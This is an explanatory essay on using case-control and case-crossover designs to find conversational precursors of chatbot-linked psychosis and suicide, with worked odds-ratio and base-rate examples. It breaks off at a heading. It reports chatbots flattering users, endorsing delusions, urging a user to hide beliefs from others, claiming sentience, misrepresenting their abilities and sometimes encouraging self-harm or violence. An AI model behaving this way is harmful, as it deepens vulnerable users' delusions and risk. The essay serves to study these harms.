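# Case-control designs for finding conversational precursors of chatbot harm

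## Chatbot harm and the need for a comparison group

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for work, advice and company, and a small number of them have become delusional, harmed themselves or died after long exchanges. Researchers want to know which patterns in the conversations come before such outcomes, so that companies and clinicians can recognise these patterns sooner or design chatbots to avoid them. Epidemiology, the study of who falls ill and why, has methods for such questions. The best known is the case-control study, which compares people who had an outcome with people who did not, and looks back at what happened to both groups beforehand.

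### The harms and the logs

Much of the concern is about delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. The Danish case report *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026) describes one. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT affirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. Three months after the upload, his family brought him to a psychiatric emergency department. The report names sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm the user regardless of merit,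 as a suspected cause.

Suicidal crises and self-harm make up the other main group. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 in February 2025. She had instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist named Harry and told it about suicidal thoughts that her human therapist, her parents and her best friend did not know about. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) lists further deaths, including that of a 16-year-old in California who had sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Such outcomes appear to be rare. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a review of health records at a large medical centre that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients.

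Most of the detail in these accounts comes from chat logs, which are saved records of what the user wrote and what the chatbot answered, in order and usually with the time of each message. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory. In NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), the transcripts of a user named Micky Small contain the messages in which ChatGPT told her the date and the beach where she would meet her soulmate. People who have come to harm may search their past harder than people who have not, and researchers who rely on interviews can mistake that effort for a real difference. A log written before the harm avoids this problem. Logs can also help clarify a diagnosis. The Danish man's psychiatrists had hesitated between two diagnoses, and they settled on mania only when they read the log, months after his discharge, and saw clearly how grandiose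 his beliefs had been.

A log still records only part of what happens to a user. Rottenberg's ran to nearly 1,800 pages, much of it recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy, but it remains unclear whether she contacted the crisis line ChatGPT recommended. Morrin and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably infer a person's mental state from a transcript, because two users may write similar things in very different states, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Physical illness can also go unrecorded. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. She also arrived at hospital with a fever and a racing heart, which doctors had to investigate separately. A user may have a second account or use a second chatbot. Conversations can also continue after the harm begins.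 The Danish man kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, so anyone looking for precursors in his log has to decide which messages came before the harm.

### Why the logs of harmed users are not enough

If a team gathered the logs of a hundred users who had become psychotic and found flattery in every one, that would establish very little. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that general-use chatbots tend to flatter and please their users rather than push back, because the business model depends on keeping people engaged. If so, a hundred logs from users who came to no harm would contain flattery too. Rottenberg's log contained recipes, which nobody suspects only because everyone already has a rough idea of how often other people ask for them. No one has a similar idea of how common most other conversational patterns are.

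Epidemiologists call a set of affected people with no comparison group a case series. In *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, Nascimento, Leiva-Escobar and colleagues (2026) accept that a case series can suggest hypotheses, but they don't count it as an epidemiological design because it can't show how common a disease is or how anything affects it. The reports above are single cases, and the closest reading of logs so far, which covers 19 harmed users, can't show how common chatbot harm is or what affects it either.

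The percentage of harmed users who share a trait can't show whether the trait is linked to harm without a comparison group. According to Dolan, 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at the medical centre were patients in their first episode of psychosis, which might mean that such patients are especially vulnerable. The 61% would be unremarkable if first-episode patients made up 60% of all the centre's patients who used chatbots, but striking if they made up 10%. Similarly, a pattern found in only 5% of harmed users' logs could be important if it appears in just 0.1% of other users' logs.

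The Danish report says it is unknown what would have happened if the man had never used ChatGPT, but it agrees with him that he would not have become ill. That judgement may be right, but it rests on the order of events and the absence of a better explanation, and at the time he was finishing a master's thesis while both parents and another close relative were seriously ill. Chat logs from a single case cannot show how he would have fared without the chatbot. A comparison group offers a substitute by showing what happened to similar people whose conversations went differently. Morrin and colleagues ask for this when they call for a move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

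### Predicting, preceding and causing

Even a study with a comparison group can overstate its findings. "This pattern is linked to harm" may mean that the pattern predicts harm, precedes it or causes it, and each claim needs its own evidence.

A pattern predicts harm if it helps to tell users who will be harmed from users who will not, whatever the reason for the link. For example, messages sent at four in the morning might predict a psychotic episode because an illness already under way is keeping the user awake. A company could still use those messages to decide whose conversations a person should review.

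To show that a conversational pattern precedes harm, researchers must date both. *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (2001), a methodological paper in psychiatry, reserves the term "risk factor" for a correlate shown to precede the outcome, and argues that many so-called risk factors are symptoms or even consequences of the disorder. Chat logs record the time of each message, but the start of the harm may be harder to date. The Danish man's family noticed a marked change in him eight weeks before he entered hospital. The messages ChatGPT wrote in the month before his admission preceded the harm if it began on the day he was admitted, but not if it began when his behaviour changed.

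Causation is the strongest claim. The same 2001 paper calls something a causal risk factor only if changing it changes the outcome. For chatbots, this would mean that fewer users fall ill when the chatbot stops the suspected behavior and nothing else changes.

Something that predicts an outcome can also make that outcome less likely. Huitfeldt (2016), in *Is caviar a risk factor for being a millionaire?*, imagines an investigator who finds that people who eat caviar are more likely to be rich. The investigator then runs a trial in which half the participants spend most of their income on caviar, and they tend to go bankrupt. Similarly, Huitfeldt notes that a past coronary bypass raises a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk, although the operation almost certainly lowered that risk. Chatbot messages that recommend a crisis line are probably far more common before a suicide than in ordinary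 conversation, because chatbots send them to people who mention suicide. These messages would predict death well, but a company that removed them for that reason might cause more deaths.

A precursor is a pattern that is more common before harm than in comparable conversations, whether or not it causes the harm.

### How a case-control study works

In a case-control study, investigators first define the harm and find the people who meet the definition, the cases. They then draw controls from the source population, meaning all the users who would have been counted as cases had they been harmed. Controls must not have had the harm at the time their case did. Each case has an index date, when the harm is taken to begin, and its controls receive the same date. For everyone, the investigators examine the same length of time before that date, the look-back window, for the exposure, meaning the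 conversational pattern whose link with harm they want to test. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking with lung cancer in a case-control study that Nascimento and colleagues count among the landmarks of the field. Nascimento and colleagues also insist that investigators choose controls without regard to exposure. Choosing controls for their calm, sensible conversations would guarantee a difference between the groups, even if the exposure had no link with harm.

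In an invented example, a platform follows 1,000,000 users for a year, and 300 of them have a first hospital admission with psychosis. The suspected pattern is a "heavy-endorsement week", meaning seven days in which the chatbot sends a user five or more messages endorsing an implausible belief. A user counts as exposed if such a week fell in the four weeks before the index date.

If the investigators start from the 300 admissions and add 1,200 controls, they need four weeks of conversation from 1,500 people. If they instead picked 1,500 users at random and waited, they would find less than half a case on average, and to collect all 300 they would have to examine the conversations of all one million users. Epidemiologists favour the case-control design for rare outcomes because it needs data from far fewer people.

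Case-control studies can save work even when a chatbot company already stores its users' messages, because a person or program must still decide which messages endorse an implausible belief. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* recommends the design when exposure is expensive to establish for a whole population, as it is here. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* sees little advantage in the design when all the data already exist, as they do in health records, but stored messages are not data on exposure until they have been labelled. Automatic labelling may become cheap enough to weaken the argument about expense, but a study of 1,500 people would still open far fewer private conversations than a study of a million.

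In the invented study, 90 of the 300 cases and 120 of the 1,200 controls turn out to be exposed.

| Invented platform | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed: heavy-endorsement week in the four weeks before the index date | 90 | 120 |
| Not exposed | 210 | 1,080 |
| Total | 300 | 1,200 |

So 30% of cases and 10% of controls were exposed. It is tempting to read the table across instead, and to say that 90 of 210 exposed users, or 43%, became psychotic. That figure means nothing, because the investigators decided how many controls to include; with twice as many it would shrink. The odds ratio does not have this weakness. It is the odds of exposure among cases divided by the odds of exposure among controls:

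(90 / 210) / (120 / 1,080) = (90 × 1,080) / (210 × 120) = 3.86

Doubling the controls would double both 120 and 1,080 and leave the result where it was.

A different sample of 1,200 controls from the same platform would give a slightly different odds ratio, so the estimate needs a margin of error. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, gives the usual formula, which uses the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The logarithm of 3.86 is 1.35, and its standard error is the square root of 1/90 + 1/210 + 1/120 + 1/1,080, or 0.159. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives 1.04 and 1.66, which convert back to a 95% interval of 2.83 to 5.26 for the odds ratio. If investigators repeated the study many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true ratio. The interval lies well above 1, the odds ratio that would mean no association. However, it accounts only for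 chance, and badly chosen controls or mislabelled messages could shift the entire interval.

Readers usually want to know the relative risk, which is how many times more likely the harm is among exposed users than among unexposed users. For rare harms, the odds ratio is very close to the relative risk. If the controls represent the platform, about 100,000 of its million users are exposed and 900,000 are not (treating exposure, for simplicity, as fixed over the year). Then 90 in 100,000 exposed users had an admission, compared with about 23 in 100,000 unexposed users, which gives a relative risk of 3.86. The two measures differ more when the outcome is common. In the StatPearls example, 17 of 100 smokers and 1 of 100 non-smokers have lung cancer, so the relative risk is 17 and the odds ratio is about 20.

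Even with an odds ratio of 3.86, heavy endorsement is a poor predictor of whether a particular user will be admitted. Of the 100,000 exposed users, 99,910 had no admission, and an alarm triggered by every week of heavy endorsement would flag more than 1,100 people for each one admitted to hospital with psychosis. The ratio also doesn't show that endorsement made anyone ill, because people who are already becoming psychotic may bring more implausible beliefs to the chatbot and so give it more to endorse.

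### A person as their own control

A case-crossover study compares a harmed person's exposure just before the harm with the same person's exposure at earlier times, so it doesn't need a separate group of people for comparison. On the invented platform, investigators would compare the four weeks before admission with four weeks from some months earlier for each of the 300 cases. The Danish man would suit such a study, since he had used ChatGPT only for mundane tasks before he uploaded his diary. Nascimento and colleagues describe a similar design in drug research, the crossover trial, in which each participant receives both treatments in random order and so serves as their own control. A case-crossover study does not randomise exposure, but it keeps one large advantage, which is that genes, upbringing and lasting temperament are the same in both periods and cannot explain a difference between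 them. Something that changed between the periods, such as a bereavement, a run of sleepless nights or the first weeks of an illness, could still explain it.

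## What the conversations of harmed users contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of harmed users' logs so far. The researchers collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, and labelled the messages for 28 patterns. The study includes no unharmed users, so it is a case series.

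### The 19 users

The researchers recruited through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel a chatbot has harmed them. They also included people whose stories had appeared in the press. They therefore received only logs that someone had already connected with harm and was willing to share. Futurism reports that the Human Line Project has received 350 cases, and the 19 studied may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured. The researchers had almost no diagnoses or medical outcomes, so "harm" mostly means harm as the users described it.

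The researchers also excluded logs that contained no delusions. Every log they kept therefore contained delusional content, and readers can learn something new only from how often it appeared.

The stories have much in common. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine logs contained discussions of whether the chatbot was sentient. Six users took up rituals, such as a coded greeting to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. After conversations about physics, one user came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another grew attached to a character in a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot, and had the chatbot play the part. One user, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, died by suicide while still messaging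 the chatbot.

The logs are very uneven in size. One user accounts for 31% of all the messages and three users for 57%, while five users contributed a single conversation each. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. (Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed parts of 18 of the logs to newer models.)

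A bigger problem for finding precursors is that the researchers did not establish when each user's harm began. Eight of the logs have no message timestamps, and the other eleven span 346 to 1,006 days. The frequencies below therefore mix messages from before, during and after the harm.

### The 28 codes and how often they appeared

Each of the 28 patterns has a code, a label with a written definition. Five codes cover sycophancy. They mark messages in which the chatbot affirms the user, paraphrases the user's words, ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas, claims that other people admire the user, or explains away evidence against the user's view. Five more cover the relationship between user and chatbot, including romantic interest and friendship on either side. Eight cover delusional content, such as implausible beliefs, mystical themes and claims that the chatbot is sentient.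 Two mark messages in which users mention isolation or a psychiatric diagnosis. The last eight cover suicidal and violent thoughts and the chatbot's replies to them.

A large language model (LLM) annotator labeled the messages according to a codebook, and its accuracy varied widely between codes. The table gives the most important results. Each percentage is the average of the 19 users' individual rates, so a user with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415.

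| Pattern | Sender | Average share of sender's messages | Users with five or more such messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | Chatbot | 65.0% | 19 |
| Ascribes grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 19 |
| Misrepresents its own abilities | Chatbot | 36.7% | 19 |
| Paraphrases the user's words | Chatbot | 36.3% | 19 |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 19 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 18 |
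| Expresses romantic interest | Chatbot | 9.1% | 14 |
| Explains away counterevidence | Chatbot | 2.7% | 16 |
| Treats the chatbot as sentient | User | 20.6% | 19 |
| Shows delusional thinking | User | 15.5% | 18 |
| Expresses romantic interest | User | 5.8% | 15 |
| Expresses isolation | User | 1.6% | 16 |

An earlier version of the study gives conflicting figures for two of these results. It reports sycophancy of any kind in over 70% of chatbot messages in one place and over 80% in another, and it reports romantic interest from 15 of the 19 users in one place and all 19 in another. In their summary, which cites the paper as published at FAccT, a computing conference, Moore and colleagues give more than 70% and 15 users. The count of 19 probably includes users who sent even one romantic message, since exactly 15 sent five or more. Moore and colleagues also describe paraphrase as the most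 common form of sycophancy in the summary, although affirmation was far more frequent by their own count.

The way of averaging matters more for some patterns than for others. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a model of mutual influence to the same logs, pooled all the messages and found delusional content in 15.3% of users' messages, almost the same as the average above. By contrast, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages to the average user but in about 21.5% of all their messages, because romance was concentrated among users with very long logs. Anyone who compared pooled messages from harmed and unharmed users could mistake the habits of two or three prolific users for a feature of harm. A case-control study avoids this by counting each person once, as exposed or unexposed.

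Many of the codes also fit ordinary conversations. For example, "You're on the right track" counts as affirmation, and a chatbot that writes "I wanted this to happen" counts as implying that it is sentient. The researchers acknowledge this, and state that their inventory describes what happened to their participants and that they do not suggest using it to classify logs as delusional or not.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

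Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages and thoughts of violence towards others in 82. Two of the researchers read every message the annotator had flagged in these categories and removed the false positives, so the counts are reliable except for any messages the annotator missed.

Moore and colleagues report that, after the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It responded worse to violent messages, acknowledging the feelings behind them in 59.6% of cases, discouraging violence in only 16.7%, and encouraging or facilitating it in 33.3%. These categories overlap because a chatbot can acknowledge someone's anger and discourage violence in the same message. The earlier version of the study also gives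 a figure of 17% for encouragement of violence, which may be a misplaced figure for discouragement, since the two are very close.

The 9.9% corresponds to only seven suicidal messages and the 33.3% to only 28 violent ones. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the figures largely describe how a chatbot behaved in a few people's conversations. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but not the chatbot's replies, and in a small validation sample human raters agreed with only three of the annotator's ten labels of replies as facilitating violence. The true share of encouraging replies could be well below a third. Even one such reply to a suicidal user is a serious failure that a company has reason to prevent. The study can't show how much these replies add to a user's risk.

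### Romantic messages and long conversations

The researchers also asked which messages come before long stretches of further conversation. For each code they fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others, to the individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The formula predicts a logarithm, so the researchers raised e to the power b₁, the coefficient of interest, to get a ratio. A ratio of 2 means that messages with the code have, on average, twice as much conversation after them as messages without it at the same relative point. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, claimed sentience or ascribed grand significance also had more conversation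 after them.

The regression can't establish that romance keeps people talking, although the researchers conclude that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations. If a conversation has L messages and a fraction f of them have passed, L × (1 − f) remain. Two messages at the same fraction can therefore differ in how many messages remain only if their conversations differ in total length. In effect, b₁ measures how much longer conversations with romantic messages are.

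In an invented example, one conversation has 100 messages and another has 1,000, and only the longer one contains romantic messages. At the 90% point, 10 messages remain in the first and 100 in the second, a ratio of ten. The ratio would be the same whether the romance kept the user talking or appeared only because the user and chatbot had already exchanged 900 messages.

Differences between users could also produce the result. Among users with more than one conversation, users' median conversation lengths ranged from 6 to 196 messages. If the people who have long conversations are also the ones who flirt with chatbots, romance will predict length even if it doesn't make anyone's conversations longer. The researchers accounted for each user contributing many messages when they calculated their margins of error, but this does not remove differences between users from the estimate itself. A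 long conversation is also not necessarily a harmful one, since someone might spend a weekend debugging software with a chatbot.

### What follows a romantic message

In a second analysis, the researchers took each message in which a user expressed romantic interest and checked whether the chatbot did so at least once in the next three messages. They compared the result with a baseline of 1 − (1 − p)³, which is the chance that at least one of three chatbot messages is romantic if a fraction p of all chatbot messages are romantic and messages are independent of one another.

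Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds of the chatbot doing the same were 7.4 times as high, and the odds of it claiming or implying that it was sentient were 3.9 times as high. The paper describes these odds ratios as "times more likely", which overstates the increases because both events are common. With p at 21.5%, the baseline probability of the chatbot expressing romantic interest is already about 52%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that probability to about 89%, or about 1.7 times the baseline. For sentience, the probability rises from roughly 56% to 83%.

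That is still a clear difference, and the researchers think their baseline is probably too high, which would make the real contrast larger. The difference shows that romantic messages from users and chatbots occur close together, but not how far one causes the other. Most of the baseline comes from conversations about physics, careers or inventions, where neither side has any reason to flirt, while a user who sends one romantic message is often in the middle of a long romantic role-play. There, the chatbot's next few messages would probably be affectionate whatever the user had just written. The same would be true for users who enjoyed the role-play and came to no harm, so the 7.4 describes how chatbots behave in romantic conversations and does not distinguish dangerous ones.

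### What former users recall

Logs contain little about the rest of a user's life. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral. Many started with practical tasks, such as creative work or productivity, and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. They often worked with the chatbot on technical projects or sweeping theories while it validated their ideas, and some came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several began to believe it was alive. Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and they described lost sleep and money and strained relationships.

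The interviews show part of the order of events, which the coded frequencies leave out. Researchers could look in dated logs for a change of purpose, from using the chatbot as a work tool to treating it as a confidant or collaborator. Lost sleep might show up as messages at night. A family's worries usually appear in the logs only if the user mentions them, and the poster *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026) reports that some interviewees rejected the concerns of people around them.

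These accounts are memories, however, and the interviewees gave them knowing how things had turned out. According to the poster, the researchers found them in an online community for people with experience of such spirals. Members of a community like that compare stories and may come to describe their own in shared terms. One interviewee said the chatbot had been "planting seeds of grandiosity", which is an interpretation reached afterwards. The study had fifteen participants by April 2026 and was still growing, but more interviews with harmed users will not show how many other people also went from using a chatbot for spreadsheets to confiding in it and were fine.

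### Candidate precursors

In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Jared Moore, first author of the log study, names the hallmarks of a spiral: the chatbot encourages grandeur and uses affectionate language, and the user wrongly believes it is sentient. The logs and interviews suggest several more patterns. All of them are candidate precursors, and each lacks a particular comparison needed to test it.

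- Frequent affirmation. Chatbots affirmed the average harmed user in 65% of their messages, but they may affirm everyone at that rate.
- Grand significance. Every harmed user received at least five messages of this kind. People who ask a chatbot about a business idea or a first novel may receive as many and think no more about it.
- Endorsement of implausible beliefs. This is the closest match to the heavy-endorsement week on the invented platform. At the average rate of 29.4%, a user would need only about 17 chatbot messages in a week to reach five endorsements. But the researchers selected logs that contained delusions, and unharmed users with a taste for mysticism or fringe physics might reach five just as easily.
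- Claims of sentience. The code covers any message in which the chatbot attributes feelings or intentions to itself, so it may be common wherever people chat with a bot for company. Its frequency among contented users is the missing figure.
- Romantic exchanges. Five of the 19 users received fewer than five romantic messages from a chatbot, so romance is clearly not necessary for a spiral. Whether it makes one more likely depends on how many unharmed users have chatbot romances.
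- Very long conversations. The longest ran to 5,067 messages, yet half of all the harmed users' conversations had 14 messages or fewer. Without lengths from unharmed users of the same chatbots, it is unclear whether even the longest are unusual.
- Dismissal of counterevidence. This made up only 2.7% of chatbot messages, but it could still matter if it is much rarer in other people's logs.
- Expressions of isolation. Sixteen users sent at least five such messages, often in logs with thousands of messages. Many lonely people use chatbots, and the study can't show whether those who come to harm mention loneliness more often.
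- A shift from practical to personal use. The interviewees described it in retrospect. It may also be what usually happens when anyone keeps a chatbot for a year.
- Failure to discourage self-harm. This can occur only after a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, so users in general are the wrong comparison. The test needs people who made similar disclosures and did not go on to harm themselves, and the study has no such group.

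## Deciding who was harmed and when it began

Testing any of these candidate precursors starts with a list of people who came to harm. Harm should be defined by something outside the conversation, such as a hospital admission or a death.

Defining cases from the chat log, which investigators already have, can produce a strong association between endorsement and harm even when endorsement harms nobody. Suppose that is true on the invented platform, and that investigators ignore hospital admissions and count as a case any user whose messages show a delusion. Suppose also that the chatbot gives a heavy-endorsement week to half of all users who bring it implausible beliefs. All 300 cases bring such beliefs, because that is how they became cases, so 150 are exposed. Of the 1,200 controls, perhaps 240 mention something implausible without meeting the definition, so 120 controls are exposed and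 1,080 are not. The odds ratio is (150 × 1,080) / (150 × 120) = 9, more than twice the 3.86 of the original invented study.

Picking cases because a chatbot appears to have caused the harm is a milder version of the same mistake. In the original hypothetical study, a first admission with psychosis counts as a case whether or not anyone suspects the chatbot.

### Health records and death records

Hospital records suit such a definition because a clinician has made the diagnosis, usually without seeing the log, and the admission has a date. But they miss people who never seek care or who go to a hospital outside the study, and linking the records to chat logs is difficult. The two main record studies so far looked for patients whose notes mention a chatbot and did not link the records to logs.

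Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings supplied by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients had notes compatible with harm. Of these, eleven had worsening delusions, six had problems with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, and 20 who used them for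 practical tasks.

"Compatible with harm" is a weak standard, and the researchers acknowledge that the patients might have got worse anyway. The search also missed many people. Clinicians in the region did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the 38 patients do not include even heavy users who never mentioned chatbots, or patients whose psychiatrist wrote only the name of a less famous product.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the source of the 61% first-episode figure, describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and their colleagues searched for AI-related keywords, kept patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and had three raters read the notes. That left 73 patients. The raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning that using a chatbot had worsened their symptoms. Another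 17 had used chatbots neutrally, for example to find recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

Лищук (2026) reports in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a Russian-language news report, that 60.7% of the AI psychosis group were in a first episode, compared with 17.6% of the neutral users and about 29% of those with delusions about AI. The neutral users are a rough comparison group, since they too had psychosis and used chatbots. The percentages correspond to 17 of 28 patients in the AI psychosis group and 3 of 17 neutral users, an odds ratio of 7.2 for being in a first episode (95% interval 1.7 to 31).

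That interval is very wide, and clinicians' note-taking could explain some of the difference. A psychiatrist seeing a patient in a first episode may ask about everything new in the patient's life to find an explanation. With a patient who has had schizophrenia for 20 years, the same psychiatrist may attribute a relapse to missed medication and never ask about chatbots. First-episode patients would then be over-represented in the AI psychosis group even if chatbots affected both kinds of patient equally. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) also reports that the rating system has no clinical validation.

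Neither study measures the rate of harm among chatbot users. The 28 Vanderbilt patients are 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there, and the 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of those in the region's psychiatric services. Both denominators include patients who never used a chatbot and leave out the many users who never saw a psychiatrist. The numerators also leave out everyone whose chatbot use went unrecorded. The share depends on the definition of harm as well, since counting only delusions would lower the Danish figure to 0.02%, close to Vanderbilt's.

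Death records include people who never saw a clinician and usually give the exact date of death. They miss all attempts and crises that people survived, as well as suicides that a coroner classed as accidents or left undetermined.

### Self-report, news, lawsuits and incident databases

Researchers who ask harmed users to come forward can find people who never went to a hospital, but not people who died. They will also rarely find people who still believe their delusions, because those people don't think anything went wrong. Someone who became psychotic after long conversations with a chatbot but blames stress or cannabis has no reason to join a support group such as the Human Line Project.

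An investigator who took cases from newspapers would study a different mix of harms from one who took them from psychiatric notes. The review *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. In the Danish notes, by contrast, delusions were nearly twice as common as suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The psychiatrist John Torous says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that what clinicians see in emergency departments and clinics looks very different from what the press worries about.

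The review counts articles rather than people, so a death covered by ten outlets counts ten times. The articles also often lack the facts a case definition needs. Only one of the 61 drew mainly on police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. More than half of the 71 gave no information about the person's psychiatric history, and only four mentioned an alternative explanation.

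Much of this news comes from lawsuits. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit requires a family willing to go public, a lawyer, and usually a damaging log. A lawyer will probably decline a case if the chatbot consistently discouraged suicide. The logs in litigated cases are therefore likely to contain more harmful replies than the logs of harmed users in general, and comparing them with controls would exaggerate the link between such replies and harm.

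Incident databases collect news reports about AI failures and over-represent dramatic events reported in English. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched two of them for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after duplicates and general stories were removed. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025, six of them about individual people. The others were safety tests and composite stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is a single entry about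 the Danish record study, but it represents 38 patients.

A rising number of cases is hard to interpret, whatever the source. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how many people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a clear increase in Danish notes that mention potentially harmful chatbot use. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. But more than half of the study period fell after the release, and Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing growth in ChatGPT's weekly users from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Most cases would probably have come after the release even if GPT-4o had been no more dangerous than earlier models.

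### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

A chatbot company can also search its own logs for cases with a classifier, a program that flags conversations showing signs of a crisis. The classifier can find people who never see a doctor, a reporter or a lawyer, but it misses those who don't reveal their symptoms in the chat.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Mengesha and colleagues still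 relied on the suicide figure in 2026, and noted that as of May Google had released nothing comparable for its chatbot Gemini.

These estimates count people who show signs of a crisis, whatever the cause. People with psychosis use chatbots too, and many of the 560,000 might have been just as ill without one. The share of Danish psychiatric patients with notes compatible with harm is also 0.07%, by coincidence.

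Mengesha and colleagues used the OpenAI figures to estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million American conversations in 2025. The estimate is probably too high, because their failure rates come from test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and OpenAI states that error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary use. But even if the true number is a hundred times smaller, about 40,000, the incident databases contain almost none of these conversations.

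Because these crises are so rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that in a given week 0.07% of the invented platform's million users, or 700 people, really are showing signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of them, which is 630 people, and misses the other 70. If it also has 99% specificity, it correctly passes over 99% of the remaining 999,300 users, but the last 1% amounts to 9,993 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

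630 / (630 + 9,993) = 5.9%

For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.94%. OpenAI makes the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases, and accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It does not give the error rates behind its own estimates. Those rates could matter a great deal, since the invented classifier would flag 1.06% of users, 15 times the true figure.

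Treating everyone flagged as a case could badly bias the odds ratio in either direction. Suppose 30% of true cases are exposed, as in the original study, and 10% of false alarms are, the same as among controls. Then about 11.2% of all flagged users are exposed, and the odds ratio drops from 3.86 to 1.13. But a classifier that looks for delusions will tend to flag novelists, role-players and people with unusual religious beliefs. Their chatbots may often endorse implausible statements, which would push the odds ratio up.

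Investigators can still use a classifier to list possible cases, then have clinicians interview the flagged users or check their hospital records. This is a lot of work when there are 16 false alarms for every true case. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read.

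### Choosing the index date

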